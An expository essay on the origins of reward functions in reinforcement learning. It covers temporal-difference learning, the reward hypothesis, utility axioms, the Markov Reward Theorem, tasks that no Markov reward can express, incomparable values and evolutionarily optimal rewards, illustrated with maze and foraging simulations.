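# Where reward functions come from, and whether an agent's motives can be defined without assuming one

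## What a reward function is and what it leaves unexplained

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how an agent can learn to act well by trying things and receiving a score. The agent may be a program that plays Go, a robot or, when psychologists and neuroscientists borrow the theory, a rat in a maze. The score comes from a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each step of the agent's experience. The higher the total, the better the agent has done. People often explain an agent's motives by saying that it wants whatever maximises its reward. This explanation assumes a reward function, but leaves open why the agent has that one rather than another, and whether a motive can be defined without assuming one at all.

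### How an agent learns from reward

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) gives the standard description. At each moment the world is in some state, such as the position of the pieces on a board. The agent takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a single number that may be negative or zero. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state.

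Some reward functions are very short. The program that mastered Go, as Mathewson (2024) recalls in *The Reward Problem*, received zero on every move, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Others are harder to design. The OpenAI team that trained agents for the video game Dota combined many signals from the game, weighting them partly by its judgment of what mattered and partly by what worked. When the team tried rewarding only wins and losses, training ran about ten times slower.

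An agent that grabbed the largest reward at every step would play Go badly, since a sacrifice now can win the game later. The theory therefore judges an agent by its return, the sum of its rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In Murphy's illustration, γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, which gives the agent a slight reason to hurry. If γ is 0, the agent considers only the next reward. One can interpret the discount as an assumption that the interaction has a 1 − γ chance of ending at each step.

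The value function, V(s), is the return an agent can expect from state s, given how it behaves. Reward and value often come apart: a state may pay nothing and still have a high value because good things usually follow it. Nobody hands the agent these values, so it has to estimate them from experience. A common method is temporal-difference learning. When the agent moves from state s to state s′ and receives reward r, it computes an error:

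δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The term V(s) is the old estimate, and the sum r + γV(s′) is a new estimate of the same quantity that uses one more step of evidence. If δ is positive, things have gone better than the agent expected, and it raises V(s) by a fraction of δ. This fraction is called the learning rate. Suppose an agent values a state at 4, receives a reward of 1 on leaving it, and arrives in a state that it values at 5. With γ at 0.9, δ is 1 + 4.5 − 4 = 1.5. With a learning rate of 0.5, the value of the first state rises from 4 to 4.75.

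### Cheese and grapes

Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, uses a toy example with two foods. In a maze version of it, a hungry animal stands at a junction where one arm leads to cheese and the other to grapes. Its reward function gives 10 for cheese and 0 for grapes. The animal starts with a value of 0 for each arm and a learning rate of 0.5.

On its first trip down the cheese arm, the animal eats and receives a reward of 10. The trial then ends, so there is no later value to add. The error is 10 + 0 − 0 = 10, and the value of the arm rises to 5. On the second trip, the error is 10 − 5 = 5 and the value rises to 7.5. Trips down the grape arm produce an error of 0 every time. The animal knows which turn leads to which arm, so it comes to turn towards the cheese, apart from occasional exploratory trips. If the two rewards were swapped from the start,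 the same arithmetic would lead it to turn towards the grape instead.

| Visits to each arm | Rewards (10, 0): value of cheese arm / grape arm | Rewards (0, 10): value of cheese arm / grape arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 1 | 5 / 0 | 0 / 5 |
| 2 | 7.5 / 0 | 0 / 7.5 |
| 3 | 8.75 / 0 | 0 / 8.75 |
| Very many | close to 10 / 0 | 0 / close to 10 |

The two animals share a learning rule, a learning rate and a maze, but one ends up seeking cheese and the other grapes, only because they started with different reward values for the two foods. Someone who knew the learning rule but not the rewards could not predict which animal would seek which food. The rule does explain other things, such as how quickly the preference forms and why the animal that prefers cheese would keep visiting the cheese arm for a while after an experimenter had emptied it.

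Sripada concludes that an animal whose rewards are 10 for cheese and 0 for grapes cannot choose the grapes over the cheese if its values are accurate and it makes no mistakes. It may still end up with grapes by accident, or because it does not know where the cheese is.

### Reward, utility, goal and motive

It is easy to slide from "cheese brings reward" to "the animal wants cheese", and the slide passes over several distinct things.

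The reward signal is the number that reaches the learner at a given moment, and the reward function is the rule that produces it. If the cheese varies in quality, the signal might be 12 on one visit and 8 on the next. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) defines the reward function for such cases as the average over the possible rewards, here 10 if the two are equally likely. Both the signal and the function are distinct from the cheese itself, which Singh, Lewis and colleagues complain in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that the usual vocabulary hides. Psychologists use "reward" to mean an object or event that an animal comes back for, while the number in the equations corresponds to a signal inside the animal's brain. They redraw the standard picture so that the learner's "environment" includes the rest of the animal, and every reward signal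 then comes from within the animal. They write that where these signals come from and what they mean is "irrelevant to RL theory and algorithms".

*Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) treats reward as a function of the agent's own actions and observations that represents the agent's preferences, not as a signal the agent receives. This makes little difference to the algorithms, but it means one would look for the origin of the reward in the agent rather than in whatever sends the signal.

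A utility function is a numerical ranking of outcomes whose expected value represents an agent's preferences. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose choices between gambles obey certain axioms acts as if it were maximising the expectation of some such function. Their theorem does not yield a reward for each step. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) showed in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* that if the agent's preferences about the future do not depend on the past, its utility takes the form of a reward for each step together with a factor that multiplies the return still to come. Utility is a plain sum of rewards only under a stronger assumption. An animal that likes variety, for example, prefers cheese followed by grapes to cheese followed by cheese. Fixed rewards for cheese and grapes cannot capture this kind of preference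 in general unless the state includes a record of the last meal. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, a reward function reflects one moment, while a utility function reflects the agent's ultimate goal and can depend on its full history.

A terminal goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is a means to something else. Reward functions often reward both. Mathewson describes how a team at Sony trained an agent to race in the video game Gran Turismo. The team first rewarded progress around the track. The agent learned to follow a fast opponent and collect the progress reward without risking a collision, so the team added a reward for overtaking. The team valued overtaking only as a way to win, but now rewarded it directly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) cites earlier work in which evolved reward functions also often encode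 instrumental goals along with terminal ones, because doing so speeds up learning.

Motive is the neutral word for what an agent is moved to bring about, whatever theory explains it. *Two notions of a goal*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes two things that people confuse here. One is the target state, such as eating an ice cream, and the other is the success metric, the value that a biological reward signal conveys when someone eats it. For the animal in the maze, the target state is eating the cheese and the metric is the reward of 10. If an experimenter delivered the 10 without any cheese, the learning rule would treat this the same as eating the cheese, because the formula for δ contains r but nothing about what caused it. The formula therefore doesn't determine whether the animal's motive was to eat the cheese or to get the 10.

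### The source question and the definition question

The source question is why an agent has this reward function and not another. In the maze, it is why the numbers are (10, 0). Mathewson calls a version of this question "The Reward Problem" and separates it from the problem most of the field works on, which is how to maximise a given reward signal efficiently. Economists also tend to take goals as given. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) observes that simple models in the social sciences often postulate a utility function and treat the agent's goals as coming from outside the model. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, think the omission is serious, because reinforcement learning's account of what an agent is consists mostly of its account of what the agent pursues.

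The definition question is whether one can define "motive" without first assuming a particular reward function. If a motive is defined as "whatever maximises R", the animal's motive is cheese when the rewards are (10, 0) and grapes when they are (0, 10). The same definition can make a motive of any outcome the animal can reach, such as sitting at the junction until it starves, if R is 1 for that outcome and 0 for everything else. The definition therefore rules nothing out until somebody specifies R. If R is (10, 0) for no particular reason, then the animal wants cheese for no particular reason, and calling cheese "what maximises its reward" doesn't explain why the animal wants it.

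Some arbitrary features of R are harmless. The animal in this maze goes to the cheese whether the rewards are (10, 0), (1, 0) or (15, 5), so the choice of units does not matter. The order of the two numbers does matter, and their relative size also matters when rewards are delayed. Suppose the reward is 10 for cheese and 8 for grapes, and γ is 0.9. If the cheese is three steps further away than the grapes, its reward is discounted to 7.29 relative to the grapes' 8, and the animal should take the grapes. Any arbitrariness in the gap between 10 and 8 therefore affects what the animal pursues.

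A defender of the definition can reply that every explanation takes something as given, just as an astronomer can predict an orbit without explaining the planet's initial position. This reply is fair when there is independent evidence about R, as when an engineer can open the program and find the number 10 next to the word "cheese". It is much weaker when the only evidence for R is the behaviour that R is supposed to explain. We would then be explaining why an animal seeks cheese by citing a higher reward for cheese that we inferred only from the animal seeking it.

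The two questions are separate because it is possible to answer either one without answering the other. Cart Pole, a classic exercise in which an agent slides a cart back and forth to balance a pole, has a reward function that gives more reward the longer the pole stays up. As Mathewson says, people decided what counted as good and wrote it into the code. That fully explains where the reward function came from, but not whether the controller has a motive, or whether having one would consist in having that reward function. Conversely, someone might propose that an agent has a motive whenever some reward function predicts its choices better than chance. Even if this definition were correct, it does not specify a particular reward function, so it would not explain why one animal likes cheese and its neighbour likes grapes.

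The two questions are still related. If having a motive is just having a certain reward function, then explaining where the reward function comes from also explains where the motive comes from. But if a motive is something more, a full history of the reward function may still not explain the motive.

Most answers to the question of where reward functions come from fall into three groups. In the first, a reward function represents preferences that a designer or an agent already has. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) starts from preferences to test Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising expected cumulative reward. In the second, reward functions come from natural selection, or from the body's need to keep quantities such as temperature within livable limits. In the third, some researchers hold that agents can make their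 own goals. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, tries to derive an agent's objectives from features of the agent itself, whereas Sripada argues that no learning process can revise the reward function it depends on. Philosophers who study desire start instead with wanting, which some explain through dispositions to act and others through pleasure or apparent goodness, and only then ask how reward relates to it.

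## The view that reward records preferences someone already has

One answer to where reward functions come from is that they record preferences that already existed. A designer wants a clean floor, or an animal wants cheese, and the reward function expresses that preference in numbers that a learning rule can use. On this view, the rewards in the maze are (10, 0) because the animal, or whoever set up its learning, already preferred cheese to grapes.

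Much of the work on this view began as an attempt to test the reward hypothesis, which Sutton proposed in 2004 and which holds that all goals can be "well thought of" as maximising expected cumulative reward. The slides for a talk on *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* credit the wording to Sutton and Michael Littman jointly. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* points out that if McCarthy and Sutton are both right, solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI.

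Reward in this sense is not pleasure. Taha, in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, reports a 2023 discussion between Sutton and the philosopher Julia Haas in which the difference was illustrated by an athlete whose training hurts but leads to the reward of achieving a goal. Sutton and Haas disagreed about exactly how reward and pleasure are related.

### Why preferences might come first

Anyone who corrects a reward function must have an idea of what they want that is separate from it, because if the first reward function had defined the goal, there would be nothing to correct. The Gran Turismo team, for example, added its reward for overtaking because it already wanted the agent to win.

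*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) uses a thought experiment to separate what a task is from how it is conveyed. Alice has a task in mind and wants Bob, a learning agent, to do it. The paper treats reward only as a way for Alice to convey the task to Bob. She may know far more about the task than Bob can perceive or represent.

Abel and Ho (2026) also argue, in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, that a reward of 7 means nothing until it is tied to a preference. They compare rewards to sentences. "Rex chased the neighbour's cat" and "The neighbour's cat was chased by Rex" differ in form but describe the same event. Similarly, two reward functions can have different numbers but represent the same ranking of behaviour.

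Their example is a runner who wants to finish the Boston marathon in under four hours and, to stay motivated, adds a reward for each day that improves on the day before. Taken literally, this scheme makes it best to keep getting slower and then faster again forever, because each improvement earns the reward. The runner can fix this by adding a matching penalty for getting slower. A 1999 result shows that, in general, such extra rewards are guaranteed to leave the best behaviour unchanged only if they equal the change in some score attached to each state. The repaired scheme assigns different rewards from the original goal, but the same training is best under both. The runner has to compare each scheme with the original goal to tell which one is harmless.

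Engineers often work in this order too. In preference-based reinforcement learning, a person picks the better alternative in each pair, and a program fits a reward function to those choices. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) note in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* that this has worked well for robots and large language models.

### How preferences yield a number

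The view needs an account of how preferences become numbers. Von Neumann and Morgenstern gave one, using four axioms about choices between gambles. Suppose an animal can have cheese, bread or grapes, or a gamble between them.

Completeness means that for any two gambles, the animal either prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity means that if it prefers cheese to bread and bread to grapes, it prefers cheese to grapes. If the animal's preferences satisfy both axioms, they rank all gambles in a single order, with ties where it is indifferent.

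The independence axiom concerns gambles that share a part. Suppose the animal prefers cheese to grapes, and two coins have the same chance of landing heads. One coin gives cheese on heads, the other gives grapes on heads, and both give bread on tails. The animal must then prefer the cheese coin, however small the chance of heads, because the bread is the same in both and should make no difference. This axiom is why the theory values a gamble at the average value of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities.

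Continuity means that if the animal ranks cheese above bread and bread above grapes, some gamble between cheese and grapes is exactly as good to it as getting bread for certain. Say that gamble has a 60% chance of cheese and a 40% chance of grapes. If we give cheese a utility of 10 and grapes 0, the animal's preferences determine that bread has a utility of 6. Without continuity, a single number for each outcome might not be enough, because one outcome could be so much worse than another that no odds would make up for the risk of getting it.

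The four axioms hold exactly when the expected value of some utility function represents the animal's preferences. The function is unique except for its zero point and its unit, so 15 for cheese, 11 for bread and 5 for grapes would represent the same preferences.

### From one number to a reward at each step

This gives a utility for a whole outcome, whereas a reward function gives a number at every step. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* connects the two by applying the axioms to histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions. These preferences don't depend on the environment, which only limits which histories can happen. One policy counts as better than another if, from some moment onwards, the agent always prefers the histories the first has produced so far to those the second has produced, even if the first started badly.

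With only the four axioms, there is already an easy way to get a reward. Let the reward for a step be the change in utility that the step brings:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

Here h is the history so far, and h·t is that history with step t added at the end. These rewards add up to the utility of the final history minus that of the empty one, because all the other terms cancel. The hypothesis is then trivially true, but the reward for a step can depend on everything that came before it. If the animal that likes variety assigns a utility of 10 to one meal of cheese but only 12 to two in a row, the first cheese earns a reward of 10 and the second earns 2. Other preferences could require the animal to remember every meal it has had. If ten different steps are possible at each moment, there are ten billion histories of ten steps, and no agent with limited memory could keep track of them all for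 long.

Researchers therefore usually want a Markov reward, which depends only on the current step. To get one, the paper adds a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. The axiom relies on choices between gambles, which can show how strong a preference is. Suppose an agent is indifferent between an even chance of A or D and an even chance of B or C. Then u(A) + u(D) = u(B) + u(C), so u(A) − u(B) = u(C) − u(D). This means the agent prefers A to B by exactly as much as it prefers C to D. Uneven odds can similarly show that one difference in utility is half or a third of another.

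The fifth axiom uses this to compare the gap between two histories with the gap that remains when the same step t comes before both. For any A and B, the agent must be indifferent between these two gambles:

- t and then A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), otherwise B
- t and then B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), otherwise A

This means adding a step t before both A and B multiplies the difference in their values by γ(t), a number from 0 to 1. Suppose t is a minute's wait, γ(t) is 0.5, and cheese and grapes are worth 10 and 0. If waiting and then getting cheese is worth 4, then waiting and then getting grapes must be worth −1, since the difference shrinks from 10 to 5. A two-thirds chance of the delayed cheese, with immediate grapes otherwise, is then worth 8/3, the same as a two-thirds chance of the delayed grapes with immediate cheese otherwise.

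The Markov Reward Theorem states that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a reward function r and a discount function γ such that

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

where t·h is the history h with step t in front of it, the empty history has a utility of 0, and the agent prefers whichever gamble has the higher expected utility. The main step of the proof is short. Let r(t) be the utility of the step t on its own, and apply the fifth axiom with h as A and the empty history as B. The two gambles must have equal expected utilities, and multiplying both sides by 1 + γ(t) gives the equation.

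Applying the equation repeatedly to a history of three steps gives r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃). When γ is the same at every step, this is the usual discounted return. The fifth axiom therefore makes utility a sum of separate rewards and fixes the discount. If γ is 1 everywhere, the rewards add up. If γ is 0 for some step, nothing after that step counts, as when a game ends. The discount here is a fact about the agent's preferences, like the rewards, whereas an engineer usually sets it by hand.

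Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh used the condition that preferences about the future do not depend on the past. This amounts to the fifth axiom if γ can take any positive value, including values above 1, which would make later rewards count for more.

The theorem also makes r unique except for its unit, because the empty history must have a utility of 0 and so nobody can add a constant. The rewards (10, 0) and (1, 0) describe the same preferences, but (15, 5) describes different ones. The difference did not matter in the maze, where each trial ended after one portion of food, but it matters over longer histories. Without discounting, an animal with (15, 5) prefers four portions of grapes, worth 20, to one portion of cheese, worth 15. An animal with (10, 0) prefers one portion of cheese to any amount of grapes. More reward functions work if only the best behaviour matters and not the full ranking,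 which is why the marathon runner could add rewards without harm.

The paper's algorithm for the conversion sorts the possible steps, along with each step taken twice in a row, from worst to best. It then finds break-even gambles, as in the bread example, and computes r and γ from the results.

### The agent's preferences or the designer's

The theorem applies whether the preferences belong to the agent or its designer. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* calls the agent's goals subjective and the designer's goals objective. Subjective goals concern what the agent observes and does, so the agent can compute the reward from its own experience. Objective goals concern what the designer observes, which may include things the agent misses. If a cleaning robot knocks over a vase behind it, the designer may see this while the robot does not, so the penalty has to come from outside the robot. The paper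 assumes that the designer sends rewards with the discount already applied, so the agent only has to add them up. Otherwise the mathematics is the same, with the designer's observations in place of the agent's.

The difference matters more for the question of where reward functions come from. When the preferences belong to a designer, we can learn about them without watching the agent, by asking the designer or reading the project's notes. An animal has no designer to ask, so we have to infer its preferences from what it does, to the extent that this is possible.

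### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

If reward functions express preferences, there may be some preferences they cannot express. Abel and colleagues looked for such cases in environments with a finite number of states. They let Alice describe a task for Bob in three ways. She can divide his possible policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones, rank the policies from great to terrible, or rank the paths he might take, as in "safely reach the goal in under thirty steps, or failing that reach the subgoal in under twenty". They allow this much detail because naming a goal often leaves too much unspecified. In a small grid with a flag and a fire, telling Bob to reach the flag quickly does not specify whether standing still is better than walking into the fire.

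"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" proves that, for each kind of task description it considers, there are tasks no Markov reward can express. One is to always move in the same direction on a grid, whether up, down, left or right. No Markov reward makes these four policies better than all the others.

A smaller example shows why. Bob passes through a left state and a right state, with actions 1 and 2 available in each, and Alice wants him to use each action in exactly one state. Suppose for simplicity that the actions do not affect where he goes next. The value of a policy is the value of his choice on the left (L₁ or L₂) plus that of his choice on the right (R₁ or R₂). The acceptable policies have values L₁ + R₂ and L₂ + R₁, and the unacceptable ones have L₁ + R₁ and L₂ + R₂. Each pair adds up to L₁ + L₂ + R₁ + R₂, so the acceptable policies cannot both be better than both unacceptable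 ones. A Markov reward cannot capture what Alice wants here because it scores each choice separately, while she cares about how the two choices relate.

The paper also describes a simpler failure, in which Alice wants Bob to take a certain action in a state he never reaches. No reward for that action can affect the value of his policy, because he never collects it.

Tasks that no reward function can express turned up in nearly every setting the team tried. They drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions, and checked which sets a reward function could express. Failures became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike. Their method runs in polynomial time and either produces a suitable reward function or shows that none exists. They also found tasks that can be expressed in each of several environments separately,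 but not with one reward function for all of them. Alice may therefore need to know which environment Bob will work in before she can write a reward function for what she wants.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* responds to both failures. If two policies differ only in a state that Bob never reaches, they produce the same histories, so someone whose preferences are about what happens has no reason to prefer either. The two-action task breaks the fifth axiom because the better action on the right depends on what Bob did on the left. Adding his earlier action to the state fixes this. The paper also objects to defining goals as policies at all, because an agent whose goal is to follow a particular policy needs only enough intelligence to carry out the instructions.

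The reply about unreachable states is convincing if goals concern outcomes, though someone who cares about Bob's character might care what he would do in situations that never arise. The repair for the two actions works, but it makes the theorem's result depend on what the designer includes in the state, because adding memory can turn a preference that depends on the past into one that a Markov reward can express. The more of the past the state has to contain, the closer the reward comes to the trivial kind that needed the whole history.

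### Goals that break the axioms

Adding memory does not let a reward function express every goal. Suppose an animal wants as much food as possible while keeping its average risk of injury at or below 10%. A careful plan yields 5 units of food at 10% risk, and a bold plan yields 8 units at 15%. The animal prefers the careful plan because the bold one exceeds the limit. Now suppose a fair coin flip determines whether the animal follows its plan or stays at home, with no food and no risk. On average, the careful plan then yields 2.5 units at 5% risk, and the bold plan yields 4 units at 7.5%. Both are within the limit, so the animal prefers the bold plan. Adding the same chance of staying at home to both plans has reversed the animal's preference. This violates independence, so no reward function can express the goal.

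A defender of the hypothesis can say that such goals are defective. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* shows that they also violate a principle weaker than independence, that the best way to continue from here should not depend on pasts that could have happened but did not. The animal with the risk limit has to take those other pasts into account, because its limit is an average over everything that could have happened. The paper suggests that this weaker principle is much harder to reject than independence. That seems right for an animal deciding what to do now, but less clear for a regulator who limits accidents across a whole fleet of cars, where the average is what matters.

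People also violate independence in their own choices. In an example from Maurice Allais, many people prefer a guaranteed $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The two choices differ only in what both options pay with 89% probability, which is $1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* answers such cases by separating goals from behaviour, since people may choose inconsistently while pursuing goals that one could state consistently. The theorem can then still apply to people's goals, but it does not describe whatever produces their choices.

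Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, drop the continuity axiom by allowing an outcome so bad that no ordinary reward makes up for any added chance of it. There is then no break-even point at which a mixture of cheese and this disaster is exactly as good as grapes. They prove that two numbers can represent such preferences, one for the chance of disaster and one for ordinary reward. The agent compares ordinary rewards only when the chances of disaster are equal. The formula for utility keeps its form, with a list of numbers in place of r(t) and a matrix in place of γ(t). The agent can still behave optimally by following a fixed rule that assigns one action to each state, whereas goals with limits on average risk may require it to act at random. But such an agent would give up any amount of ordinary reward for the slightest reduction in the chance of disaster,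 and Shakerinava and colleagues accept that objectives which cannot be traded off may be uncommon in practice.

*Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2023) includes an example in which the agent judges any plan with some chance of an unacceptable event by that chance alone, and ranks it below every safe plan. Mixing the same small risk into a good safe plan and a mediocre one makes them equally bad, so the preferences violate independence as well as continuity. No reward function can express them, yet a best policy still exists. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) keeps completeness and transitivity but lets the agent's treatment of delay and risk depend on its entire history. An agent can therefore have definite preferences and a best way to act on them without a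 reward function in Sutton's sense.

### Values that have no common measure

The objections so far concern how an agent ranks its options. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) questions whether an agent can always rank them. Drawing on the philosopher Ruth Chang, it suggests that happiness and justice may be incomparable, and that even ordinary experiences, such as a walk on the beach and a breakfast, may lack a common measure. The completeness condition rules out such cases. The objection does not dispute the theorem in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, which Abel also co-wrote. It questions whether all goals meet the theorem's conditions.

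Incomparability is different from indifference. If someone is indifferent between two jobs, a slightly higher salary for one of them should settle the matter. If the jobs are incomparable, the person may still be unable to say which is better after a small rise. The axioms rule this out. Someone who finds the jobs equally good, and likes the first job better with the rise, must prefer the improved job to the other.

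One reply is that a purpose often supplies the missing measure for comparing options. Chang observes that a stick is not greater than a billiard ball in general, but it may be greater in length. Similarly, a company that builds a self-driving taxi has to decide how much delay to accept for a given gain in safety, and that decision makes the options comparable for that taxi. This is a reasonable defence of using reward functions for particular products, but it does little to support a hypothesis about everything we mean by goals and purposes, because the decision may create a trade-off that was not in anyone's values before.

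Forcing people to choose can also misrepresent their preferences. Many systems learn from human comparisons in which a person must pick one of two answers. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that a person who has to choose between incomparable options will look irrational to the system that is learning from her. She may choose at random and reverse her answer when shown the same pair on another day, and the system has no way to record that she had no preference.

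Drago and colleagues respond by letting people label a pair as incomparable. They point out that von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves had doubts about completeness. Their method fits a reward with several components, such as speed and safety, and treats one path as clearly preferable only when it does better on all of them. It assumes that the designer knows the number of components in advance. The data are also harder to fit, and there is usually no single best policy, only a set of policies in which none beats another on every component. The reward function still records preferences, including the gaps in them. If incomparability is real, a single number is not always enough, but preferences could still exist before the reward function that records them.

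Hamidi and Deacon object on biological grounds that completeness and independence both fail for living things. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan call preferences just another language for describing goals, alongside rewards and possibly others. If so, preferences may not be the foundation either. Abel and Ho leave open whether a theory of goals should start from rewards, which are easier to compute with, or from the preferences that give them meaning.

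### Where the preferences come from

An animal that prefers cheese and one that prefers grapes can both satisfy all five axioms. The theorem derives a reward function from either animal's preferences, and it explains why that function assigns one number to each step and why the agent should add up those numbers with a discount. It does not explain why either animal has its preferences.

For a designed system such as the Cart Pole controller, this view can still be a good answer to where the reward function comes from, because we can ask the designers what they wanted. For an animal, the problem of circularity returns. If we infer both a preference and a reward function from the same choices, they express the same information, so neither can explain the other.

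The view makes similar progress on the definition question, because it lets us define a motive as a ranking of histories, without a reward function. But as with the definition in terms of R, we can't use this definition to determine what a given animal wants until somebody specifies the animal's ranking.

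## The view that evolution and bodily needs set the reward

An animal has no designer who could tell us its reward function, but biologists can study its ancestry and body without first observing its choices. If its ancestry or bodily needs determine its reward function, they could provide independent evidence for the numbers (10, 0), which its choices alone cannot provide.

### Searching for the fittest reward

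Singh and colleagues turned the appeal to ancestry into a well-defined search. It needs an agent with a fixed way of learning, a set of candidate reward functions, a range of environments in which the agent might live, and a fitness measure F, which assigns a number to a whole life. F might count offspring, for example. To test a candidate r, one draws an environment at random, lets the agent live and learn there with r as its reward function, and applies F to the resulting history h. The optimal reward function r* is the candidate with the highest average fitness:

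r* = arg maxᵣ E[F(h)]

The average covers both the different environments and the different lives an agent might lead in each.

This puts one search inside another. During its life, the agent learns which actions bring reward, without receiving F. Between lives, selection changes only the reward function, based on the results. Singh and colleagues expect the two searches to find different facts. Animals can inherit a reward for food because food helps them wherever they are born, but each animal has to learn the way to the nearest food because it differs from place to place.

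The obvious candidate is the fitness-based reward, which gives the agent reward for exactly what F counts, such as 1 for each birth and 0 at all other times. If this reward is among the candidates, the optimal reward can't do worse. Two simulations tested whether the optimal reward could do better.

In the first experiment, the agent lived on a 6 by 6 grid divided by walls into four rooms, with boxes in two of the four corners. A closed box always contained food. When the agent opened a box, it had one step to eat before the food escaped, and the open box then had a 10% chance of closing at each step. Fitness was the number of meals. The team tried 54,000 candidate rewards, which could depend on whether the agent had just eaten and on whether each box was open, half-open or closed.

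In one version, food was available throughout a life of 10,000 steps. In the other, the agent lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first half. The best reward function beat the best fitness-based one in both. It rewarded eating, but it also gave a hungry agent a higher reward when a box was half-open than at other times. In the second version, the reward was −0.01 when the agent was hungry and a box was half-open, and −0.05 when it was hungry otherwise. The agent therefore spent the half of its life without food running between the boxes and opening them, and it already knew how to do this when the food arrived. With the fitness-based reward, the agent mostly waited beside one box for it to close. It ate less often as a result, because a box stayed open for ten steps on average and the walk to the other box usually took less. Some reward functions made the agent open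 boxes even more often, but then it spent too little time eating.

In the second simulation, a bird searched for worms at the ends of three corridors. Each time it ate one, a new worm appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird could not see a worm until it reached the worm's location, and its model of the world did not include where it had already looked. The candidate rewards had two parts, one for eating and one for novelty. The novelty part was 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. Repeating an action immediately earned 0, and returning to it after ten steps earned 0.9.

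| Reward function | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Average worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random movement) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded only for eating did far worse than one that moved at random, because after finding a worm in one place it kept predicting another there and got stuck. The best reward function gave novelty nearly seven times the weight of eating, which made the bird leave places it had just searched.

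### Why the best reward can differ from fitness

The bird needed a reward for novelty because of its poor memory. In *The Optimal Reward Problem*, Sorg (2011) ran the same task for longer and added a bird that kept track of where it had looked. This bird ate 0.115 worms per step, while the forgetful bird ate 0.075 with the best reward function Sorg could find for it, so the novelty reward made up for only part of its poor memory.

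Sorg, writing about engineers, distinguishes the designer's reward function, which evaluates the agent, from the agent's own, which guides its behavior. In the evolutionary case, fitness takes the place of the designer's reward. An agent with no limits on what it could know, remember or compute would do as well as possible with the designer's reward function. But a limited agent makes mistakes, and a different reward function can steer it away from them.

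To test this, Sorg let the bird see the worm but limited how many steps ahead it could plan. A bird that planned eight steps ahead could always foresee reaching the worm, so changing its reward didn't help. Changing the reward also didn't help a bird that could not plan at all. For birds with planning limits between these two, the novelty reward did help, in some cases as much as planning two steps further ahead.

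The best reward function depends on the agent's limits. In another of Sorg's environments, a dark room lay between two places where food appeared, and the agent could not tell the two halves of the room apart. When rewarded only for eating, it kept entering and leaving on the same side, expecting to sometimes come out on the other. The best reward function penalised the agent for visiting places where its predictions had been poor. Sorg compares this penalty to anxiety. With it, the agent went around the room, and its food intake rose from 0.014 to 0.090 per step.

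The best reward function can reverse the designer's ranking. In Sorg's Fish-or-Bait task, a worm is worth 0.04 to the designer and a fish is worth 1, but to catch a fish the agent has to carry a worm across the grid without eating it. The agent takes about 12,000 steps to learn this. If it lives for between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, it can learn to fish but has too little time left to benefit from the skill, and the best reward function strongly rewards worms and penalises fish. For lifetimes of 26,000 steps or more, the best reward function rewards fish and penalises worms. With the designer's own ranking as its reward, the agent needed a lifetime of about 40,000 steps to benefit from fishing.

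If natural selection set the rewards in such a world, a short-lived animal could come to dislike fish even though each fish added 25 times as much to its fitness as a worm. To work out what an animal wants, we therefore need to know how long it lives, how it learns and what it can perceive, as well as what would increase its fitness.

People may show a milder version of this. Sorg cites the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who discuss why many people stay afraid of a snake after learning that it is harmless. A general fear of snakes makes sense if people are bad at telling dangerous snakes from harmless ones and a mistake can be fatal. Samuelson and Swinkels argue that someone who fully understood how the world works would do best, in evolutionary terms, to value only the number of their descendants. Without that understanding, it helps to value things like food and sex directly.

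*Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) proposes to reward simulated agents much more directly for fitness. In one version, an agent receives a reward for each living related genotype, in proportion to how similar that genotype is to its own, and has to learn for itself how to keep those genes alive. Sorg's results suggest that such a reward could work well for a capable learner but give a limited one too little guidance.

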